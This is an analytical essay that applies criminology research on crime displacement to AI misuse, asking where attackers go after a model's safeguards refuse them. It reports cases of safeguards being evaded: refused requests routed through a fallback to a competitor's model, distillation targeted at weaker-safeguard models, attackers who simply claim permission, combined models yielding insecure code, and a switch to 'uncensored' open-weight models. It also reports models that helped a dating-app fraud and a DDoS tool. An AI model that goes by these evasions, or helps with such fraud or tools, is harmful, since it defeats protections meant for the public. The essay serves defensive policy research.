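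A government that wants to reduce misuse has good reason to start with the capable model that has the weakest safeguards, because strengthening them helps no matter what share of blocked attackers switch models. A company with strong safeguards has less reason to act as if the weakest point decides the risk. If it relaxed its safeguards because a competitor's model was easy to break, attackers among its users would no longer need to switch, and they could use its most advanced abilities, which they could not have found elsewhere.

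## What research on crime and terrorism says about displacement

The value of a strong safeguard depends on how many blocked attackers go elsewhere, and tests of AI models can't measure that. Criminologists have studied the same question since the 1970s, mostly by looking at what happened around a street, shop or car park after somebody protected it. They call it displacement when blocked offenders switch to another target, place, time, method or offence. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, writes that it has been a central concern for supporters of crime prevention for many years.

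### Six ways for crime to move

Reppetto (1976) distinguished five forms of displacement in *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon*. In *Crime Placement, Displacement, and Deflection*, Barr and Pease (1990) added a sixth, in which new offenders replace the old ones. The table uses the example of a hypothetical railway company that posts a guard at one station's bicycle racks during the day to stop thefts.

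| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | The thieves come at night |
| Place | They steal bicycles at the next station |
| Target | They take motor scooters from the car park |
| Method | They pretend to be owners who have lost their keys |
| Offence | They pick passengers' pockets |
| Offender | Police arrest the thieves, and other people take over the trade |

Barr and Pease also pointed out that displacement can be benign. If the thieves turn to something less serious, the guard has done some good even though the number of crimes is the same. Displacement can also be malign, for example if thieves who can no longer take unattended bicycles start robbing cyclists.

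A security measure can also reduce crime against targets it doesn't protect. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) calls this diffusion of benefits and proposes two explanations. Offenders may not know where the protection ends, so they avoid unprotected targets as well. Or they may decide that crime in the area takes too much effort for the reward. If bicycle thefts also fell in the streets around the station, where the guard never goes, that would be diffusion of benefits.

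### Why only part of the crime usually moves

Criminologists often explain partial displacement with rational choice theory, which treats offenders as people who weigh what a crime would bring them against its effort and risk:

net gain = chance of success × takings − effort − chance of arrest × cost of arrest

Suppose four thieves each net $40 from a bicycle stolen at a train station. A guard then makes stealing there unprofitable. The nearest alternative is a shopping centre, where bicycles are worth the same but each thief would have to travel, learn the place and find somewhere to sell.

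| Thief | Extra cost of moving | Net gain at the shopping centre | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives beside the shopping centre | $5 | $35 | Moves |
| Lives across town | $30 | $10 | Moves, but steals less often |
| Would have to work on a rival gang's patch | $70 | −$30 | Stops |
| Stole only because he passed the racks every day | $50 | −$10 | Stops |

Two of the four thieves move, and fewer than half of the thefts move with them. Displacement would be complete only if every thief had an alternative that was still worthwhile and stole as often as before. Those conditions are hard to meet, because the thieves could always have gone to the shopping centre but preferred the station.

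Few offenders make this calculation, and some act in anger or on impulse, so rational choice theory fits planned crime best. Impulsive offenders should switch targets even less often than the theory predicts, because the urge may pass before they find another one.

The same reasoning predicts almost complete displacement among people who value their goal highly enough that moving is still worthwhile. A block can also lead offenders to look for alternatives and find one that suits them better, and they may then commit more crime than before.

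### Measuring the share that moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised the weighted displacement quotient to measure displacement. Calculating it requires crime figures from before and after an intervention for three areas: the protected area, a neighbouring area where offenders might go, and a control area. The control should be unaffected by the intervention, so that it shows how crime would have changed anyway.

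quotient = change in (neighbouring area ÷ control) ÷ change in (protected area ÷ control)

The table works through an invented example with burglaries.

| Area | Before | After | Before ÷ control | After ÷ control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Neighbouring | 100 | 130 | 0.10 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| Control | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.03 ÷ −0.10 = −0.3. Burglaries fell by 100 in the protected area and rose by 30 in the neighbouring area, so 30% of the reduction was displacement and the town had 70 fewer burglaries overall.

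A quotient of zero means that crime in the neighbouring area followed the general trend. At −1, the neighbouring area gained as much crime as the protected area lost, and below −1 the intervention increased crime overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. The quotient only makes sense if crime in the protected area fell relative to the control, since otherwise there was no reduction that could be offset or spread to the neighbouring area.

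The control area can change the result a great deal. Suppose burglaries there had dropped from 1,000 to 800 over the same period, with the other figures unchanged. On that trend, the protected area would have had 160 burglaries without the measure and the neighbouring area 80. The measure therefore prevented 60 burglaries, but the neighbouring area had 50 more than expected. The quotient is −0.83, so displacement offset most of the gain. A researcher without the control figures could not tell this case from the previous one.

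The quotient's accuracy also depends on which neighbouring area is chosen. If the burglars moved to a town 30 miles away, the area next door would look unaffected. If they moved into the control area, crime would rise there and the prevention measure would look more effective than it was. Because the quotient counts every crime equally, it doesn't show whether displacement was benign or malign.

### What happens to ordinary crime

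Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed projects that made crime harder or riskier by changing its setting, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they began with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 gave some information about displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations looked for several forms of these effects, so there were 574 checks in total. For each check, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was consistent with either effect.

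Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the original reduction. When crime did move in these studies, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the reduction.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Many of the evaluations were designed too weakly to support confident conclusions, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The review also left out targeted police operations, so it provides little evidence about crackdowns.

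The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crime that moved or the share of projects that caused displacement. Evaluations averaged between five and six checks each. If each check had an independent 26% chance of finding displacement, about 82% of evaluations would find at least one form of it. The checks were surely not independent, so the true share is probably lower, but displacement of some kind could still be common. Phillips (2011) reanalysed published studies and found some displacement in 63% of cases, with a higher figure in studies of offenders themselves. Her results and those of Guerette and Bowers may conflict less than they seem to.

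Most evaluations were designed to test whether a measure worked, with displacement as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd and colleagues, 2006) reports a controlled study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made displacement its main subject. Police worked intensively on two small areas, one with a lot of street prostitution and the other with a lot of drug dealing, but did nothing extra in the surrounding blocks. Observers recorded what they saw in the target areas and the surrounding blocks in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each, and the researchers interviewed offenders.

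Crime did not simply move into the next few blocks, which if anything improved too. The interviews suggest that offenders had reasons to stay where they were. Sex workers knew their regular customers' faces and cars and felt lost elsewhere, and a dealer who moved risked a fight with whoever already sold in the new spot. Rational choice theory would predict that drawbacks like these discourage moving, though few people outside those markets would have thought of these particular ones.

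The study covered only two sites, both markets where sellers and buyers need to know where to find each other. Burglars don't depend on a particular street in this way. But reviews of other police operations have reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) conclude that displacement is far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefits seems more likely. In one part of their analysis, crime fell in most of the surrounding areas, although they could not test that result statistically.

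Crime might also move further than the next few blocks, where studies of small areas would miss it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures in medium-sized or large areas and found that displacement was not common there either. None of the 43 studies was a randomised experiment.

In all this research, displacement is hard to detect when it is spread over a large area. Police can easily see that burglaries fell by 100 in one neighbourhood, but if the burglars scatter across a city with 10,000 burglaries a year, the 1% rise elsewhere is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A change of offence is even harder to trace, because the new crime may look nothing like the old one. The evidence is therefore good that crime seldom moves in bulk to the nearest similar target, but weaker on whether offenders switch to other kinds of crime.

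### Terrorists and fraudsters

Studies of terrorism have found much more displacement. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly figures for different types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types. This let them check whether, for instance, the number of kidnappings differed from the prediction after airports installed metal detectors.

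Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. After governments fortified their embassies, barricade missions fell in the long run but assassinations rose, perhaps because attackers could still reach diplomats outside the building.

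A study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders's later analysis found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced the hijackings one for one. Landes could not have seen this shift because he looked only at figures for hijackings.

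Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) combined five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes, reports their results as about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Dividing the second change by the first gives −1.09, which as a displacement quotient would mean that displacement slightly more than cancelled the drop in hijackings. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant.

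That ratio is less certain than it looks. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988 and probably counted many of the same attacks, so the five results aren't independent. The figures also count every attack equally, although a hijacker may hold hundreds of passengers and an assassin usually kills one person. A government might reasonably accept more assassinations in exchange for fewer hijackings. CrimeSolutions rates airport screening as promising because of its effect on hijackings.

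A rise in kidnappings after 1973 might also have come from groups that had never intended to hijack a plane. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, therefore studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. If the detectors diverted anyone, it would be these groups. Some kinds of attack, target and weapon showed displacement and others showed diffusion. Even for terrorists, then, it is probably too simple to assume that each blocked attack is replaced by another.

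Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, conclude from a broad review that many counterterrorism policies have bad side effects because attacks move or the policies provoke a backlash. They note that terrorist groups adjust their mix of attacks and their finances in response to what governments do. After governments cracked down on terrorist funding in 2001, for example, groups soon turned to ransoms and informal ways of transferring money.

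Gaibulloev and Sandler think governments rely too much on defences that deflect attacks and too little on weakening terrorist groups. If one country guards its airports, a group may attack a less secure country instead, but if that country weakens the group, every country the group might have attacked is safer.

Displacement can also be extensive when the motive is money. In Böhme and Moore's example, British card fraud moved online after chip cards arrived. A stolen card number was worth nearly as much on a website as a copied card had been in a shop, and the fraudster no longer had to face a cashier. But online shopping was growing quickly in the same years, so some of the rise in online fraud would have happened without chip cards.

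### Two ways to protect a car

The best evidence on when protection displaces crime comes from Lojack, a small radio tracker that two countries used differently. Installers hide it somewhere in a car. If the owner reports a theft, the company or the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a tracker used in the United States that thieves could not tell was in a car. They found that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. They therefore found no sign that thieves had moved to the suburbs or to other offences.

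A study of Lojack car trackers covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides. Five years after the system reached an area, only about 2% of cars there had a tracker. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that every three trackers in central cities prevented one theft a year. At that rate, a hundred trackers would prevent about 33 thefts a year, far more than would normally occur among a hundred cars, so most of the prevented thefts must have involved cars without trackers.

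So few trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If a share q of cars has a tracker and a thief takes n cars at random, the chance that he takes at least one with a tracker is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With trackers in 3% of cars, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year for parts has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a tracker. At 100 cars a year, the chance is 95%. One tracker can lead police to the whole business, and in Los Angeles alone Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops. Hidden trackers are unlikely to deter someone who steals a single car to use in a robbery, because he runs only a 3% risk.

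In Mexico, by contrast, Ford's dealers advertised Lojack so heavily that thieves knew which models to avoid, even though nothing on the cars showed that they had a tracker. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install Lojack free in certain new models, beginning in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and in three more states in 2002. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to find out what thieves did instead of stealing those models.

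He compared theft risk before and after Lojack arrived, allowing for each state's own trend and for differences between car models. The usual approach would compare states that had Lojack with states that didn't. He decided against it because, if thieves had moved to the states without Lojack, theft there would no longer indicate what would have happened without the programme.

| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change |
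|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in Lojack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), not significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), not significant |

The Lojack programme prevented 119 thefts a year but caused 22 elsewhere, offsetting about 18% of the reduction. Most of the displaced thefts occurred nearby. In the third of states nearest to the programme, up to 320 kilometres away, the theft risk for Lojack models rose by 156%. Estimates for states further away were smaller and not statistically significant.

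Thieves mostly did not switch to other models parked in the same street. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because they supplied a market for spare parts, where a door from one model can't replace a door from another. For such a thief, the closest substitute for a protected Ford was the same model in a neighbouring state. A researcher who had treated other cars in the same state as the "neighbouring area" would have seen an apparent fall of 298 thefts and concluded that Lojack had produced a large diffusion of benefits.

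The 18% covers only the group of cars in which thefts clearly rose. The estimate of −298 has a standard error of 236, so the true change could plausibly range from about 760 fewer thefts to about 165 more. An increase of 165 would cancel the whole gain. The evidence on whether car thieves switched to other crimes is also weak. In the Lojack states, convictions for kidnapping and drug crimes did not change noticeably, but convictions for theft rose by about 10%. That rise could reflect chance, better policing of car thieves or a move to other kinds of theft.

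### Why visibility matters

Visible protection shows an offender which targets to avoid and which are still safe to attack. A Mexican thief who avoided the Fords advertised as having trackers in Jalisco could steal a Ford in a state without the programme at no extra risk. In the United States, any car might have a tracker, so a thief could lower his risk only by stealing fewer cars.

Mexico's visible programme also included a small amount of hidden protection. After a year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the tracking service. Only 60% did, and thieves could not see who had paid. The deterrent effect was almost as strong in the second year (44%) as in the first (51%). Thieves may not have known that the service lapsed, but the result fits the American finding that putting trackers in some cars can protect nearly all cars.

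Besides what thieves could see, the two countries differed in their car markets and police forces, and the two studies covered different decades. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of visibility as an experiment would. Still, the difference is in the direction the theory predicts, and it is hard to see why the demand for parts would make American thieves leave unprotected cars alone.

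People have too little incentive to buy hidden protection. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional tracker was up to 15 times its cost, but that the owner received less than a tenth of that benefit. Most people would therefore rather let their neighbours pay for it. People have more reason to buy visible protection because it benefits them directly, partly by shifting crime to others. Ford nevertheless saw no increase in market share and ended the programme in 2006.

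### When to expect displacement

Four conditions make displacement more likely: moving is easy, a close substitute exists, the offenders are determined, and they can see what is protected. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the studies above.

| Case | Cheap to move? | Close substitute? | Determined offenders? | Visible protection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey City street markets | No | No | Mixed | Yes | No clear displacement nearby |
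| Lojack in the United States | Yes | Yes | Often | No | Theft fell generally |
| Lojack in Mexico | Only to nearby states | Yes, the same model | Often | Yes | About 18% moved |
| Chip cards in Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much fraud moved |
| Airport metal detectors | Partly | Yes, other attacks | Yes | Yes | Perhaps all of it moved |

Moving is harder when an offender has more to learn or rebuild. A Jersey City sex worker who moved a few streets away had to find new customers there. A fraudster with a list of stolen card numbers could start shopping online the same day, and someone refused by an AI model may only need to open an account with another company.

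A substitute is close if it serves the same purpose, even when it looks different. Hijacking a plane and kidnapping a businessman require different skills, but both give a group hostages to bargain with. Two cars on the same street may look interchangeable, but a buyer who wants one may have no use for the other. A planner therefore has to know what offenders want before predicting where they will go.

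Determined offenders put up with a worse alternative. Vijlbrief (2012) describes how Dutch producers of synthetic drugs switched to other chemicals when the authorities restricted the ones they used, and the drugs became more dangerous. This was malign displacement of method. However, determination is difficult to measure in advance, and analysts risk calling offenders determined only after they have moved.

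No study has tested the four conditions together. There are too few cases to say how much each one matters, or whether hidden protection would deter an offender as committed as a terrorist. A terrorist may plan only one attack, and a small chance of failure deters him much less than it deters a thief who takes the same chance every week.

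## Where blocked attackers go: other models, other tools or other aims

An AI model's refusal is a visible form of protection, like the advertised car trackers in Mexico. The attacker learns at once that the model is guarded and can look for one that isn't. Opening an account with another company takes minutes. Two of the conditions for displacement, visible protection and easy switching, therefore usually hold. The other two, a close substitute and a determined attacker, vary by route. The ratings below are rough judgements.

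| Route | Cheap to move? | Close substitute? | Who is likely to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, same company | Yes | For easy tasks | People who don't need the best model |
| Competitor's model | Yes | Often | Anyone moderately determined |
| Open-weight model | Needs hardware or a host | If it is capable enough | People with some skill or a need for secrecy |
| Tools without AI | Only for people with the skills | Slower, but often adequate | Established groups |
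| Less guarded harm | Yes | Only if it serves the same purpose | People after money, groups with several aims |
| Giving up | Yes | None | The curious and the impulsive |

Most evidence on what attackers do comes from AI companies' threat reports, which cover only people the company caught. If 950 of 1,000 refused attackers gave up and 50 moved elsewhere, the reports could describe only some of the 50 who moved, and a reader might conclude that all refused attackers do.

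### A weaker model from the same company

In one case, attackers chose models by how weak their safeguards were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes how the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

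Zhipu is unusually good at choosing a substitute because its staff build models and can compare safeguards. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, was also only part of its substitute. Zhipu had the other company's model solve hacking exercises and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

A biology case suggests the same movement, though less certainly. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that the biology classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these two, and that the two models provided mainly clerical help.

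Anthropic observed that the researcher used weak models, but it inferred the reason. It describes no blocked attempt on a stronger model, so habit or price might also explain the choice. If Anthropic is right, the displacement was benign, because the safeguards reduced what the researcher could get from Claude even though they did not stop the project.

Banned attackers often return to the same company under another name. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. A ban does little to disrupt people who have a supply of accounts, so it gives them little reason to look for another model.

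### Did attackers avoid Fable, or had they not got to it yet?

Only one misuse case in Anthropic's report, a distillation attempt, involved Fable or Mythos models. The public can't use Mythos, so its clean record is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Criminals do want such models. A Russian-speaking group or individual tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, but none worked.

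Fable's record is harder to interpret. Attackers may have avoided its safeguards, as Zhipu did, or they may have had too little time with it between its launch and withdrawal in June. Several operations in the report could not have used it, because Anthropic had banned the accounts in three of its five biology cases by the end of May and uncovered a large dating-app fraud in April.

An invented example shows how much the conclusion depends on unknown figures. Suppose ten operations were still running after Fable's launch, and each would have had a 20% chance of using Fable if its safeguards had been ordinary. The chance that none of them used it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so this result would be only mildly surprising. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that none used it would be about 0.1%, and the safeguards would be a much better explanation than luck.

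Attackers with a working setup on an older model may be slow to switch, which is a reason to expect the lower figure. Investigations also take time, so an operation that began in July might not appear until the next report. But Anthropic keeps most Fable traffic for 30 days, which should make misuse of that model easier to find.

Timing could therefore account for most of Fable's clean record. Zhipu's behaviour is much better evidence that Fable's safeguards drive people away. A report covering a full year of Fable's availability would be a fairer test.

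### A competitor's model

In another of Anthropic's biology cases, in May 2026, the company's classifier blocked a grant application for research meant to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

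After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. One of the platform's tests counted a forbidden request as a failure if it reached Claude.

A middleman like this removes much of the effort that keeps ordinary offenders from switching systems. Each scientist might have disliked opening a new account and learning a new system, but once one developer had done the work, dozens of people could switch without effort, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, so the case shows how easily blocked users can move rather than how many attackers do.

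Much of the other evidence of attackers using several models does not involve refusals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding actors who seemed to use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) gives two examples from that report. A Russian operator had ChatGPT write prompts, apparently for another company's video model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek.

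The dating-app fraudsters divided their work among models in a similar way. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the fraudsters had hired, and a third model made profile pictures. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, so the fraudsters did not need other models to get around refusals. They used several models for ordinary business reasons, though having accounts with several providers would make it easy to switch if one model began to refuse.

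### An open-weight model

Companies can't see what attackers do after leaving their services, but an attacker's own computer may hold a record. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected logs that attackers had left behind while using AI coding tools. In one case, a Spanish-speaking criminal wanted an AI agent to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused. After trying for a long time to persuade it, the criminal switched to an "uncensored" model, probably an altered open-weight one, which did the work. In at least one attack, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

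In the same logs, many attackers had no need to move. Most got past refusals by simply claiming they had permission. Another attacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model supplied the basic tool before it began to object, and the attacker then kept arguing with it rather than trying another model.

Some criminals who think they have moved away from monitored models are still using them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, a service sold on underground forums as a private, self-hosted AI for cybercrime. It ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google closed the accounts involved. Google found that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones instead.

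Running an existing open-weight model is much easier than building one. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist material. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), about a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the benchmark from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and its willingness to cooperate determines how much of that capability an attacker gets.

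Once an attacker has an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the main limit is therefore the model's ability. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. If the gap for a task were six months, a perfect safeguard on the closed models would delay a patient attacker by about six months. An attacker who couldn't wait would have to find another route or give up.

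### Several models in combination

Attackers can also take only the refused part of a project to another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether combining two models could produce harmful results that neither would produce alone. Using Claude 3 Opus with the weaker open-weight model Llama 2 70B, they obtained code with deliberate security flaws in 43% of attempts, compared with at most 3% for either model alone. The stronger model never had to produce anything harmful, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

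The 43% comes from particular tasks and models that are now old, so it is not an estimate for current systems. But real operations have a similar structure. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used a model on local computers, so Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help but did not affect the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher likewise connected software built with Claude to a model on an internal network.

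The two cases are not clear examples of displacement, because Anthropic does not report that a refusal led either user to the local model, and a wish for secrecy could explain the choice on its own. They do show that an attacker can keep using a well-guarded model for ordinary engineering and do the sensitive part elsewhere, which a company would miss if it looked only for customers who leave.

### Tools without AI

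OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish how the planners managed after the refusal. The wider programme used locally run models, mostly Chinese ones, but it also had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An organisation of that size could have written the plan with another model or with none, so a refusal inconveniences such a group but doesn't take away its ability to plan.

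Skilled hackers may be in a similar position. Saxe points out that a well-resourced team can already break into any organisation it chooses with traditional methods. Novices have fewer alternatives. Cisco Talos found people who asked the model how to run the code it had just written for them, and they could hardly have continued alone. Safeguards are therefore most likely to stop the least skilled attackers, if no other model helps them.

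Terrorists may often do without AI for a different reason. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, another West Point article, argues that they have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A group planning an attack with familiar weapons might lose little if every chatbot refused to help. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because cheap and familiar methods are not close substitutes for them.

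A banned attacker can also keep using what a model has already built. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time of the ban the group had a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

### A less guarded harm

The changes of aim that companies have observed are mostly small. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. This was benign displacement, because the campaign continued in a form less likely to get a particular person arrested or killed.

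Other attackers changed only their wording. A Turkish company selling an election-manipulation service for Malaysia met several refusals, negotiated milder phrasing and kept building the same service. In a count of topics, this might look like a shift to a less serious harm.

None of Anthropic's cases describes someone who failed to get help with a weapon and then turned to fraud. This is weak evidence for Adam Gleave's view that different harms mostly attract different people. If someone who had sought help with a poison opened a new account to write scam messages, they would look like any other fraudster, and investigators would have no reason to connect the two accounts.

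Some attackers could easily shift between harms because they already commit several. A French-speaking criminal linked to the hacking collective ShinyHunters stole login details and also ran a shop for stolen payment cards. One Iranian account was used for reconnaissance of American warships and for work on software to monitor Iranians inside Iran. If a company blocked one of these activities, the people involved would already have the skills and contacts for the other.

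Conventional weapons are the most important substitute for a violent group. An article on the defence news site Breaking Defense (2026) argued that AI developers should give conventional threats nearly as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts. Anthropic reported the same month that it had recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

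The history of metal detectors and kidnappings shows that terrorists have changed methods before, which gives that proposal some support. However, if most terrorists prefer simple weapons to begin with, few of those who ask about bombs will have switched because a biology filter blocked them. The better reason to guard against conventional attacks is the harm those attacks cause.

### Giving up

Nobody has counted the attackers who stop after a refusal. Google describes a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused the group's attempts to create forbidden tools, and Google then disabled its accounts. The group may have stopped, found another model or written the tools itself, and Google's records could look the same in all three cases.

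The crime research suggests that some people give up when blocked, especially those who act on impulse or wanted to cause harm only if it was easy. These people are also the least likely to appear in threat reports, so the lack of documented cases is not evidence that giving up is rare.

### Do serious attackers use monitored models at all?

People who study AI misuse disagree about how attackers choose a model. FAR.AI expects them to shop around until they find a weak one. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. A third view is that switching takes effort and each failed attempt gives a company another chance to notice the attacker.

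Saxe's argument implies that if serious attackers use open-weight models anyway, strict cyber filters on closed models mainly hinder defenders. Saxe would therefore make the best cyber abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

Many capable attackers use monitored models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. One belonged to a spying operation that had broken into government targets in several countries. Anthropic's September report also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data.

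Attackers sometimes choose a monitored American model even when they have an obvious alternative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. Chinese open-weight models were available, and Chinese strategy favours running them locally. OpenAI does not know why the operators chose ChatGPT, but they may have found it better or more convenient.

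These cases show that some serious attackers use monitored models. Saxe claims only that serious attackers don't rely on them heavily, which can't be tested with company records because those records omit attackers who avoid the company's models. For example, Anthropic could ban hundreds of hackers a year even if nine in ten hackers used something else.

Attackers seem to fear exposure less than Saxe assumes. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement kept giving ChatGPT internal status reports after it had refused to plan the campaign. Iranian propagandists who hid their location from Anthropic repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Attackers can't see when monitoring is working, just as car thieves in the United States couldn't see the hidden trackers. But an attacker knows that nobody monitors a model on his own computer, whereas the thieves couldn't tell which cars were safe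 to steal.

The evidence fits a mixture of the three views better than any one of them. Attackers use the best convenient model while it helps them. When it refuses, many first argue or rephrase. The more determined ones move the refused part of the work elsewhere, and those who need secrecy may do that part on their own machines from the start. FAR.AI's prediction is therefore the better one for determined attackers, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that all blocked attackers behave like them.

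### How to detect movement

Researchers could use the weighted displacement quotient to estimate the share of misuse that moves. It compares the change in a neighbouring area with the change in the protected one, after allowing for the general trend. They would need to count misuse instead of burglaries. The table shows an invented case in which company A strengthens its cyber safeguards.

| Place in the quotient | What to count | Quarter before | Quarter after |
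|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Cyber misuse of company A's models | 400 | 200 |
| Neighbouring | Cyber misuse of company B's models | 300 | 420 |
| Control | Influence operations on both companies' models | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The control rose by 20%, so without the new safeguard company A could have expected 480 cases and company B 360. The safeguard prevented 280 cases at A, and B had 60 more than expected. The quotient is about −0.21, so roughly 21% of the prevented misuse moved to B. Ignoring the general growth in misuse would put the share at 60%, because B's cases rose by 120 while A's fell by 200.

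The counts should cover only cases in which the attacker got useful help, since a stronger filter could increase failed attempts while reducing harm. The control should be a kind of misuse that the new safeguard doesn't affect and that blocked hackers are unlikely to take up. Influence operations would be a poor control if many of the groups running them also hacked.

Researchers would also need a separate calculation for each place attackers might go: company A's older models, company B's models, and less guarded harms such as fraud. A researcher who checked only one of these could miss the movement, as with the Mexican car thieves.

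Company A can't do most of this with its own ban data, which cover only its own service. Even there, the number of bans depends on both the number of attackers and the share the company catches. Suppose 1,000 people misuse its models and it catches and bans 20% of them, or 200 people. If half of the 1,000 then leave and the company doubles its detection rate to 40%, it will again ban 200, so its ban count will stay the same even though 500 attackers have left.

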